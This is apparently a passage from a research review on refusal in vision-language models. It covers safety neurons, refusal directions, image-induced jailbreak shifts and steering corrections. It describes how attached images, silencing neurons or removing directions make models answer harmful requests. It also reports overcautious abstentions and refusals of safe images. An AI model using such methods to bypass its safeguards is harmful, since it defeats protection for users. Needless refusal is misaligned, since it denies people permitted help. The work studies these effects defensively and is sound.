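Models that refuse typed requests more often also tend to refuse rendered text more often. The five models that refused typed requests least often appear in the same order for rendered requests. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between typed and rendered requests is 0.89, compared with 0.56 between typed requests and pictures. We would expect this if models handled typed and rendered requests similarly, but the evidence is weak because several of the models are closely related and most of the difference between the two correlations comes from one of them, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking.

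That model and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which both write out their reasoning before answering, have the two largest gaps. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its refusal rate was 43 points lower for the harmful pictures but only 6 points lower for the rendered requests. Reasoning may let a model settle on an innocent reading of a picture, which is rarely possible with a written request. Checking this would require reading the models' reasoning.

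Earlier models showed a starker contrast between text and pictures. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 harmful pictures and had a model write a caption for each. They asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful reply for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the pictures of guns. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%. These rates cannot be compared with those in the table, because describing a gun is less clearly harmful than giving instructions for a dangerous activity.

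### The same image with a different question

Models refuse the same image at very different rates depending on the typed message. The next table shows the average refusal rates of the ten models, in per cent. Li and colleagues report results with the neutral message for only two of the image conditions.

| Image | Harmful message | Neutral message | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | | 2.6 |
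| White square | 92.5 | | 4.6 |
| Random noise | 93.1 | | 7.2 |
| Ordinary photograph | 95.0 | | 13.9 |
| Harmful picture | 90.9 | 65.3 | 18.0 |
| Request in print | 89.4 | 87.5 | 29.2 |
| Request in handwriting | 89.9 | | 27.1 |
| Request as a poster | 90.9 | | 22.3 |

When the typed request was harmful, the choice of image made little difference to refusals on average. Printing the request in the image as well did not raise the refusal rate, although the rate was already too high to rise much. Individual models did react to the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of typed requests without an image but 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture before complying.

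With the harmless message, harmful pictures raised refusals by only about four points more than ordinary photographs did. Li and colleagues take such results as evidence that refusal depends mainly on the typed words. But a model should usually answer an unrelated question beside a disturbing picture, so a low refusal rate here is good behaviour and does not show that the model overlooked the picture. The neutral message is a better test of whether pictures affect refusal, and there they clearly do. Some refusals beside ordinary photographs may be complaints that the photograph does not help with the question.

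Printed requests raised refusals of harmless questions the most, but not in every model. Qwen3.5-9B refused all the printed requests under the neutral message. Under the harmless message, it refused 10.6% of the time, about as often as with random noise (10.4%) and less often than with a harmful picture (17.5%). Harmful words in an image are therefore not enough to make this model refuse; the typed message must also prompt the model to use them. The message cannot affect visual tokens that come before it, so the difference must arise at later tokens.

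*V-DEAL* reports that refusals by six video models also depended on the typed question. Shown the same harmful videos, the models refused 53.1% of the time on average when the question was openly harmful. When the question sounded harmless but concerned the same topic, they refused 14.2% of the time and gave harmful help 48.3% of the time. The harmful answers were real failures, unlike the answers to unrelated questions in VISAFE-EVAL.

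The models labelled the main features of the videos with 81% to 96% accuracy, so poor understanding of the videos does not seem to explain the failures. Their hidden states suggest that harmful videos produce a weaker refusal signal than harmful text. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question scored lower along the refusal direction than a harmful typed question without a video. In four of them, the video still raised the score above that of the harmless-sounding question alone.

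### How the researchers searched for safety neurons

Li and colleagues call a neuron a safety neuron if changing its activity makes a refusal less likely. Each model has about a million candidates, too many to test one by one, so they worked in three steps:

1. **Screening.** They gave the model 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. They then looked for neurons whose activity differed unusually strongly between the two groups, which left about 2,000 candidates per model.
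2. **Testing.** They patched the 500 leading candidates one at a time and measured the average fall in the first-token refusal score on 250 harmful requests.
3. **Retesting.** They silenced the confirmed neurons and searched again for backups, for up to three rounds in all.

Changing almost any neuron shifts the score slightly, so they also tested 300 control neurons. With $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ for the average fall caused by neuron $n$, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ for the mean and standard deviation of the falls caused by the controls, the test statistic is

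$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}.$$

If the controls lower the score by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and a candidate lowers it by 0.012, then $Z_n = 0.011 / 0.002 = 5.5$, far outside the controls' normal range. Li and colleagues confirmed a neuron only if its effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

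This search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, or roughly 0.01% of the total. The first round found 38% to 78% of them, so a single search would have missed many backups. In the five models where Li and colleagues plot the neurons' locations, they lie mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. This concentration may depend on training. *SafeNeuron* (2026) freezes a model's safety neurons during safety training to force it to build redundant ones, and reports that refusals then survive better when neurons are removed.

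To find visual safety neurons, Li and colleagues built a second collection, VISAFE-DETECT, with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images, each paired with the neutral message. They applied the same tests and searched one more type of component than they had for text, but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, 40 in all. Gemma-4-31B had none, although it refused more than 90% of the harmful images. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also had none, but it refused only 5.7%, so there was little refusal behavior to trace to neurons.

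The visual neurons had large effects on new images from the same collection. Silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals of these images by 40 points. The effect disappeared on VISAFE-EVAL, whose pictures come from other sources. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images in VISAFE-DETECT, so the neurons may respond to features that are common in that dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is spread over many neurons. The result would also fit several narrow mechanisms, each concentrated in a few neurons and useful only for certain kinds of picture.

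The search may also have missed some neurons because it measures refusal by the first token of the reply. If a model tends to describe a harmful picture before declining to help, a neuron could affect the refusal without changing the first token much.

### What happens when the neurons are silenced

Silencing the text safety neurons reduced refusals far more than silencing the visual neurons did. Refusals fell by an average of 43 points across all image conditions when the message was harmful, and by 20 points when the message was neutral and the picture was harmful. Silencing the visual neurons changed refusals by less than one point on average with the harmful message. With the neutral message and a harmful picture, the changes ranged from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 24.0.

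General damage to the models does not explain the effect of silencing the text neurons. Silencing them raised perplexity by at most 7.4%, and it changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

The 20-point fall shows that refusals of pictures also depend on neurons that the researchers had found using only typed requests. In Gemma-4-31B, silencing these neurons lowered refusals by 26.7 points for harmful messages and 26.4 points for pictures with the neutral message. In Qwen3.5-9B, the falls were 8.0 and 32.7 points. The name "text safety neurons" is therefore slightly misleading, because they seem to be part of a general refusal mechanism that both typed requests and pictures activate.

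The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Refusal rates fell by an average of 19 points on typed requests from the sources used in the search, and by 10 points on an independent set called Do-Not-Answer. The 43-point drop comes from VISAFE-EVAL, where the models refused almost everything before the intervention, so their refusal rate could fall further.

Silencing neurons may also remove the stock wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. This is less of a concern for the averages of 43 and 20 points, which come from the GPT-4o judge rather than from matching stock phrases. But the search for neurons relied on the first-token score, which favours neurons that affect stock openings. To compare the two effects, Li and colleagues divided the fall in refusals found by the judge by the fall found by matching stock phrases. A ratio near 1 suggests that the decision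 changed, and a ratio near 0 suggests that mainly the wording did.

On the 472 typed requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. In Gemma-4-31B, it was 0.97 on these requests but 0.09 on Do-Not-Answer. Whether the same neurons mainly affect the decision or the wording can therefore depend on the set of requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an earlier study of text-only models, found that safety neurons overlap heavily with neurons for helpfulness, but did not determine how safety neurons influence a reply.

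### Do five directions hold text refusals, and fifty visual ones?

Li and colleagues also compared text and pictures by removing directions from the hidden states. They used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, which ranks directions by how well they separate harmful from harmless examples. They removed the top one, two, five and so on at a single layer, and counted responses containing stock refusal phrases. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, beside the change from removing the same number of random directions.

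| Directions removed | Typed requests | Random, typed | Pictures | Random, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect levels off at about five directions for typed requests but keeps growing up to fifty for pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that safety for text is concentrated in those few directions, while safety for pictures needs at least fifty.

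The figures for this model only weakly support that conclusion. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by just five points, so most refusals of typed requests did not depend on those directions. An effect can level off because the method has captured the whole mechanism or because it has found little of it. Arditi and colleagues greatly reduced refusals by removing a single direction, though they found and removed it in a different way.

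For pictures, subtracting the effect of removing random directions leaves a fall of 25 points when one direction is removed, 22 for five and 28 for fifty. A single direction therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect that is specific to harm. Much of the larger fall seen with more directions comes from removing more of the hidden state, regardless of its content.

In three other models, removing fifty directions instead of five also lowered refusals of pictures further. The drop grew from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Li and colleagues report results for random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL, so it is unclear how much of this growth is specific to harm. The best evidence that refusal of text depends on a few directions comes from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five text directions lowered refusals by 48 points and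 removing fifty lowered them by 52. That model refused pictures too rarely for a comparison.

### A written request states its intent

Text in an image might trigger more refusals because it is more explicit than a picture. A written request names the harmful act and asks for help with it. With a picture of a knife or a bottle of pills, the model has to infer what the user wants, and many such pictures have innocent interpretations.

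Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the typed words expressed the danger, but to 53.3% when only the picture did. The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe replies and found that 37% ignored the dangerous element in the image, while the other 63% dealt with it but raised no safety concern. In one case, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its components. Recognizing the object was not enough to make the model respond safely, although the reply cannot show whether the model had an internal signal of harm.

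Explicit wording also affects a model's hidden states. Xiao and colleagues paired each unsafe picture with two typed prompts that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one harmlessly worded. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the hidden states for the two versions were close together along an axis for general meaning but far apart along an axis for refusal.

The researchers suggest that the models pay too little attention to dangerous parts of a picture. At the layers where refusal arises, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on typed tokens, while harmful visual tokens received 3.0% of the attention on image tokens. These percentages are hard to compare because one word is a large share of a short message, whereas an object may cover only a few of several hundred visual tokens. The researchers also compared typed requests that the models had refused with pictures that they had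 failed to refuse, so some of the difference comes from how the examples were chosen.

The captions that Xu and colleagues used match a picture's content more closely, but even a caption singles out the gun and omits most of the background. VISAFE-EVAL renders the request itself, so its written and pictured versions differ in explicitness as well as in form. Rendering a caption of each harmful picture and sending it with the neutral message would reduce the difference in explicitness. If models still refused the rendered captions much more often than the pictures, that would suggest that form itself affects refusal.

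### Whether rendered text takes the same route as typed text

Li and colleagues' explanation depends on rendered words producing internal activity similar to that of typed words. This is plausible because, in some models, the attention heads that read text in images overlap considerably with those that retrieve typed text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found that models answer questions about rendered text almost as accurately as about typed text when the font is large and standard. The printed requests in VISAFE-EVAL were similarly easy to read.

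A model can read typed text and text in an image with similar accuracy but still process them differently. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), models are far less likely to reason step by step when text is given as an image. If a model's decision to refuse depends partly on its written reasoning, skipping that reasoning could change the decision even when the model has read every word correctly.

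In their neuron experiments, Li and colleagues searched for neurons using typed requests and harmful pictures, but not requests rendered as text in images. They also do not report how silencing the text neurons affects refusals of rendered text when the typed message is neutral. Their average for the harmful message includes images with rendered text, but the typed words alone can cause a refusal in those cases. The explanation of how rendered text triggers refusal is therefore partly an inference from its high refusal rates.

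It is reasonable to infer that rendered text depends on the text neurons, since typed requests and pictures both do. But this shared mechanism cannot by itself explain why models refuse words more often than pictures. Words would have to activate these neurons more strongly, possibly because their wording is explicit.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the view that text and pictures differ in how they activate refusal. They located the layers at which harmful text made words of apology much more likely. When they added the average hidden state of a caption to the hidden states of the matching picture at those layers, the models avoided harmful replies more often. But this also gave the models a verbal description of the picture, so the experiment does not show whether the picture lacked information about harm or carried it in a form that later layers could not use.

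Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, sorted harmful requests in ten languages by whether the danger came mainly from the image or from the text, and found moderate overlap between the safety neurons involved in the two types. Silencing the safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B raised the rate of unsafe replies from 30.7% to 51.2% for image-led risks and from 19.6% to 58.4% for text-led ones. Silencing random neurons instead gave rates of 26.1% and 20.7%, respectively.

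The two studies are compatible if refusals of pictures depend on many neurons with small individual effects. Shi and colleagues took the most active 3% of feed-forward neurons in each layer and excluded those that were also highly active on harmless inputs. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not test the remaining neurons one at a time, so their set could include neurons that affect refusals only in combination.

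Steering experiments provide evidence that refusal signals learned from text can affect how models respond to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions from typed text also work on images and video, but unevenly across models and layers, and that they make models refuse safe inputs too. Xiao and colleagues got a more selective effect by steering with the difference between hidden states for openly harmful text and those for risky combinations of image and text. Adding this difference at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, just before the layers where steering most readily produces refusal, raised the refusal score much more for risky inputs than for harmless ones. They interpret the difference as an early signal of risk rather than a direct push towards refusing.

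They then refined this direction and tested it by steering models as they answered harmful requests rendered as images. Harmful replies fell from 20.2% to 1.8% in Qwen3-VL-32B and from 22.8% to 0.4% in Gemma-3-27B, while scores on ordinary questions about images changed by less than one point. Steering with a direction derived partly from typed text can therefore make a model refuse rendered text, but the experiment does not show that models rely on the same direction when they refuse rendered text without steering.

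## How an attached image moves the internal refusal signal

Attaching an image changes the hidden states of the tokens after it, even if the typed request is unchanged. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, report that adding even a blank image to openly harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, by 28%. Newer models seem less sensitive. In the ten that Li and colleagues tested, adding a white square to a harmful typed request barely changed the average refusal rate.

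### Splitting the shift in two

Let $h(I, T)$ be the hidden state at the last token, at one layer, for an image $I$ and typed text $T$, and let $h(T)$ be the state for the same text alone. The shift that the image causes is the difference between the two vectors. For any direction $d$ of length 1, it splits into a part along $d$ and a remainder:

$$\Delta h = h(I, T) - h(T) = (\Delta h \cdot d)\,d + r, \qquad r \cdot d = 0.$$

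Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and $d = (0.8, -0.6)$ points from refusing towards answering. A typed request alone gives the state (1, 5), whose projection onto $d$ is $0.8 - 3.0 = -2.2$, on the refusing side of zero. Attaching an image changes the state to (6, 5), whose projection is $4.8 - 3.0 = 1.8$, on the answering side.

The shift is (5, 0). Its reading along $d$ is 4, so the part along $d$ is (3.2, −2.4) and the remainder is (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting only the part along $d$ from the state with the image gives (2.8, 7.4). This returns the reading to −2.2, its value without the image, but keeps the remainder, which may hold what the model needs to describe the image.

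Two research groups have built corrections on this subtraction, using different directions and different text for the comparison. Wei and colleagues remove the image, so their shift includes everything the image adds. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, replace the image with a caption that the model writes, so their shift is closer to the effect of form alone, to the extent that the caption captures the picture.

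### The image makes the request look safer

Zou and colleagues argue that an image makes a harmful request look safer to the model than it is. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, mostly with requests in which the typed text leaves out the dangerous object and the image supplies it.

At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on the captioned versions were right about 90% of the time. Probes trained and tested on the versions with images were right only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes trained on the captioned versions and tested on the versions with images were right about 60% of the time. They labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. If images had only made the signal less clear, we would expect the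 probes to label more harmless inputs unsafe.

They then computed a safety direction, pointing from harmful text to harmless text, and measured how closely the shift caused by the image aligned with it. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Adding a blank image to a harmful text request also moved the model's internal state towards the safe side, which suggests that part of the shift comes from the presence of any image.

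Their correction, ShiftDC, subtracts the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction. They tested it on MM-SafetyBench, a set of requests in 13 risky areas, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Model | Typed request | Generated picture, before and after | Written key phrase, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
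| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 → 38.0 | 69.3 → 39.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 → 30.1 | 60.5 → 32.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 → 40.5 | 72.0 → 43.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 → 37.1 | 69.0 → 41.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 74.4 → 45.4 |

These results fit the explanation only partly. In three of the five models, pictures produced fewer harmful replies than typed requests did, although they should have produced more if any image makes a request look safer. These are averages, and the results varied widely between areas. For illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful replies rose from 10.2% with typed requests to 25.1% with pictures. After the correction, all five models gave fewer harmful replies than they had to typed requests, so ShiftDC did more than cancel a loss of safety caused by the image.

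The last column shows the opposite of the pattern in newer models, which refuse requests rendered as text in an image more often than pictures. The test images here contain only a key phrase from the request, so the text in them does not show what the user wants. The models tested here also date from a time when developers did little safety training with images.

### The model recognises the harm but does not refuse

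Wei and colleagues object that when Zou's group moved the harm into the image, it also had to reword the typed request, and the new wording alone could cause the answer. Ideas such as fraud are also hard to convey in a picture, so the model may not understand what the user wants. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harm in the typed text and added images when they studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

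In all three, the hidden states formed separate groups for harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused and harmful inputs that it answered. In LLaVA at layer 19, the direction in which the states varied most separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the direction with the second most variation separated refused inputs from answered ones. Linear probes classified the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the answers to harmful inputs contained warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the harm, but that the image moves it into a distinct state in which it does not refuse.

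The evidence that the models recognize harm is weaker than the near-perfect probe results suggest. The harmless examples came from a collection used to train LLaVA and the harmful ones from two safety test sets, so a probe could separate them by style or images without detecting harm. The search for warnings also counted phrases such as "please note that", which appear in many answers that involve no danger.

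The separation between refused and answered requests is more convincing, because both groups came from the same test sets. A jailbreak is a case where a model answers a harmful request it should refuse, and Wei and colleagues compute a "jailbreak direction" that points from the refused requests to the answered ones. Images shifted answered requests further along this direction than refused ones, and they barely shifted harmless inputs. The shift also depended on the image's content. It grew as the researchers removed noise from a harmful image, and it was larger when the image matched the request more closely.

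Their correction, JRS-Rem, acts only when the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction exceeds 0.2. The shift in the toy example has a cosine of 0.8, so the method would correct it. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with images, and on MM-SafetyBench. The images combined a picture with written keywords.

| Part of the shift removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
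|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half of the part along the jailbreak direction | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| All of the part along the jailbreak direction | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| The same length along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

The random control shows that the effect depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. Moving refused requests in the opposite direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. The direction also does not seem tied to one topic, since directions computed from a single category, such as privacy violations, reduced harmful answers in the other four HADES categories nearly as well as the general one.

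Wei and colleagues also ran ShiftDC on the same requests. It lowered LLaVA's rate from 84.9% to 72.9% on HADES and from 81.4% to 45.7% on MM-SafetyBench. JRS-Rem had an advantage on HADES because the researchers computed its direction from HADES requests, although they left those requests out of the test. It had no such advantage on MM-SafetyBench and still did much better than ShiftDC.

### What would separate the two explanations

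JRS-Rem's direction runs from refused to answered requests, so moving a state back along it should produce more refusals whatever made the model answer. The method's success therefore does not settle why the model answered.

Zou's safety direction has a related problem. It probably mixes harm with refusal, because it compares harmful text, some of which the model refuses, with harmless text, which the model nearly always answers. Both groups also measured states at the last input token. Zhao and colleagues had found that, in text-only models, states at that token reflect refusal more than harm. Zou's probe may therefore label a state safe even when the model has detected the harm but is about to answer anyway.

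Both explanations could also be right about different requests. The model may fail to connect the picture with the question when only the picture reveals the danger, but it seems less likely that a blank image hides harm that the typed words state outright. Wei and colleagues found that their jailbreak direction separates refused from answered requests fairly well when the harm is only in the image. They did not test whether harmful and harmless inputs are equally easy to separate in that case, and Zou and colleagues found a failure on that point.

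A better test would use openly harmful typed requests that a model refuses on their own but answers when an image is attached. The image would have to come before the request so that the request's tokens can attend to it. The explanations would then imply different results on measurements that Zhao and colleagues have already developed for text.

| Measurement once the image is attached | If the request looks safer | If the model recognises the harm but does not refuse |
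|---|---|---|
| Harm score at the end of the request | Falls towards the harmless range | Stays in the harmful range |
| Refusal score at the end of the template | Falls | Falls |
| Reply when asked whether the prompt could cause harm | Changes to "No" | Stays "Certainly" |

The test would also need matching harmless requests as a control. Both explanations predict a lower refusal score, so the existing demonstrations that refusal can be restored are consistent with either one.

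### Does cautious behaviour suppress the use of the image?

Conversely, a tendency to refuse could reduce the model's use of the image. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested this in *When Safety Overrides Vision* with Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision. They took 2,000 image questions from each of three ordinary datasets, VQA-v2, GQA and POPE. The POPE questions are about whether a given object is in the picture. Each model was given every question twice, once with instructions to answer concisely and once with instructions to be safe and cautious, and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

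The second prompt doesn't mention harmful requests, so "safety" here means avoiding unsupported claims. These abstentions resemble the refusals for lack of evidence that Suresh and colleagues studied, and they may involve different internal activity from refusals of dangerous requests.

The cautious prompt made Qwen3-VL abstain on 32% of VQA-v2 questions, 28% of GQA questions and 56% of POPE questions, up from zero in each case. Phi-3-Vision's abstention rates rose from 4–7% to 36–44%. LLaVA-v1.6 changed least, reaching at most 13%. When asked whether there was a fork in one picture, Qwen3-VL changed its answer from "Yes" to "Not visible" under the cautious prompt. Other abstentions are easier to defend, such as one on a question about where some animals live. The model had first answered "the zoo", which a photograph may not establish.

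To find out whether the models still used the image when they abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the score of the reply's first token. At layer $l$, the visual influence is

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}},$$

where $z_l$ is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The influence persisted through the layers for answers and abstentions alike. The researchers conclude that the models still see the evidence and hold back the answer.

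The measure supports only part of that conclusion. If a reply begins with "Not", $V_l$ shows how much the sharp image affects the score of "Not", so it does not show that the model still favours "Yes" internally. A more direct test would track the score of the answer the model gave under the first prompt. The researchers' layer-by-layer plots also complicate the claim that visual influence survives intact, because the captions describe it as weaker in the deep layers when Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-v1.6 abstain.

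Gupta and Chakraborty then computed a direction from abstentions and answers under the cautious prompt, and subtracted it from the models' hidden states. This gives better evidence about what the models could have answered. The table shows some results before and after the subtraction, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
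| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

In Phi-3-Vision on POPE, the intervention replaced abstentions with correct answers, and errors fell. The cautious prompt had clearly kept good visual information out of the replies. In Qwen3-VL on the same questions, correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and wrong ones by 30. Because POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, the recovered answers were about as accurate as random guessing. Either many of these abstentions were justified, or the intervention damaged the model's ability to use visual information.

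A cautious instruction can keep a model from expressing visual evidence in its answers, but how often this happens depends on the model and the questions. The experiment changed only the instruction, so it does not show that training a model to refuse harmful requests has the same effect.

Gupta and Chakraborty reduced abstentions more by subtracting the direction in late layers than in early ones. Kompella and Mahajan found the reverse when they steered Sarvam-30B towards refusal. The results may conflict because Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted the raw difference between the two averages. Such differences tend to grow with depth, so the later interventions may have been larger.

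### Refusal directions from text, tested on images

If images and text share a refusal signal, a direction computed from typed requests should also make models refuse harmful images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tests this by asking models to describe safe and unsafe images from the ViSU collection. The typed message was harmless, and only the picture varied. Without steering, Qwen3-VL-8B declined to describe 14.2% of the unsafe images, and Molmo2-8B declined 0.2%.

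The researchers computed the refusal direction from typed requests alone, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then amplified whatever part of the hidden state already lay along it:

$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Steering with this direction made Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at the great majority of layers. But at some layers, the direction was nearly useless for telling them apart. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 at layer 10, it refused to describe 96.4% of the safe images.

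This is because Gemma 3's hidden states for safe and unsafe images both fell on the refusal side, apparently due to something images share regardless of content. The formula multiplies a state's existing reading along the refusal direction, so a positive reading for a safe image also grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reading is 6 for an unsafe image and 5 for a safe one, and the model refuses above 8. With $\alpha = 1$, the readings become 12 and 10, so the model refuses both.

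To remove the common part, the researchers showed each model images of random plain colours, averaged the hidden states, and subtracted this average from the state of every new image. If the coloured images have an average reading of 5.5 in the same example, the centred reading is 0.5 for the unsafe image and −0.5 for the safe one. The full method, called MARS, pushes a state towards refusal only if its centred reading is positive. It limits the push to the distance between the state and the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for accepted text, and it chooses the layer using text alone. As few as eight coloured images gave similar results to 128.

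The table shows the percentage of images that each model refused to describe.

| Model | Unsafe: no steering | Unsafe: MARS | Safe: MARS | Unsafe: no centring | Safe: no centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 97.9 | 14.8 |
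| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 66.4 | 5.3 |

In Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, the correction was selective only with centring. Without it, both models refused safe and unsafe images alike. The benefit of centring is less clear in the Qwen models. The gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe images was 83 points without centring and 76 with it in Qwen3-VL, and it shrank from 61 to 51 in Qwen3.5. Centring there reduced refusals of safe images, but it also increased the number of captions for unsafe ones.

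Refusing to caption an unsafe image is also not always the right response, since a content moderator may need a description of a violent picture. The captioning test is therefore better evidence that the refusal direction transfers than that the resulting behaviour is desirable.

The direction also increased refusals of harmful videos paired with harmless typed questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. It even helped in LLaVA-1.5-13B, although that model had refused just 33 of the 100 harmful typed prompts, which left few refusals to compute the direction from. That low rate is also a reason for caution about the two explanations above, which both rely heavily on the 7B version of the same model, because an image has less refusal to weaken in a model that already answers most harmful text.

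These findings seem to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images move states towards the safe side, but the two studies measured different things. Zou's group compared each image with its caption, whereas the raw reading in the captioning test compares a state with zero, which may not lie between refusing and answering. The models, layers and typed messages also differed. In both studies, the presence of an image moved the state along a safety-related direction regardless of what the image showed, and a direction derived from text became more useful once researchers subtracted some of that movement.

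### Refusing by topic, and how little the picture contributes

Some developers want a model to refuse topics that are harmless but outside its job. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a method for this, CR-VLM, and tested it on four open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They permitted some school subjects and forbade others, so the refusals did not depend on danger.

Their models seldom obeyed a typed instruction to refuse a topic, so comparing hidden states with and without the instruction would have revealed little about refusal. They appended the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", to each forbidden question and recorded the hidden state as the model processed it. They then subtracted the average state for the questions alone to get a steering vector, and trained a small added network to make this change for forbidden questions and leave permitted ones unchanged.

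In one test with biology questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 95% of the forbidden questions with the method, 54% after ordinary fine-tuning and none when the researchers relied on a typed instruction. Adding the part of the method that protects permitted questions cut the steered model's refusals of those questions from 97% to 0.5%, while its refusals of forbidden questions stayed at 95%.

Yang and colleagues also argue that steering at late text tokens can leave the image with only a weak effect on the refusal. They give this as the reason for an extra training step, which compares the states for forbidden and permitted images without any question and rewards the network for changing states in a similar direction.

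The image plausibly contributes little to refusals produced this way, because the steering vector comes from the word "Sorry" and not from anything in a picture. That small contribution is weaker evidence about refusals that arise without steering. The wording of a school question also often reveals its subject, so a model could sort most of the questions correctly without using the image. A stronger test would keep the question the same and vary the picture so that the right decision changes.

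### What the corrections cost

A correction that makes a model refuse more can also make it refuse harmless requests or answer ordinary questions less well. The table gives the main results for the three methods that aim to restore refusals of harmful inputs. MME, MM-Vet, ScienceQA and MMMU test general ability with images.

| Correction and model | Harmless inputs | General ability |
|---|---|---|
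| ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested by Zou and colleagues | No increase in inputs the model labelled unsafe on two of three tests, and a slight fall on the third | MME: 1,863 → 1,864 |
| ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested by Wei and colleagues | | MME: 1,755 → 1,573 |
| JRS-Rem, LLaVA-1.5-7B | | MM-Vet: 32.1 → 31.6; ScienceQA: 64.0 → 64.0 |
| JRS-Rem, Qwen3-VL-8B | | ScienceQA: 86.8 → 85.3; MME: 2,030 → 2,015 |
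| MARS, InternVL3.5-8B | Refusals of safe images: 0.5% → 10.3% | MMMU: 51.3 → 51.4 |
| MARS, Qwen3.5-9B | Refusals of safe images: 0.1% → 0.6% | MMMU: 50.8 → 38.2 |

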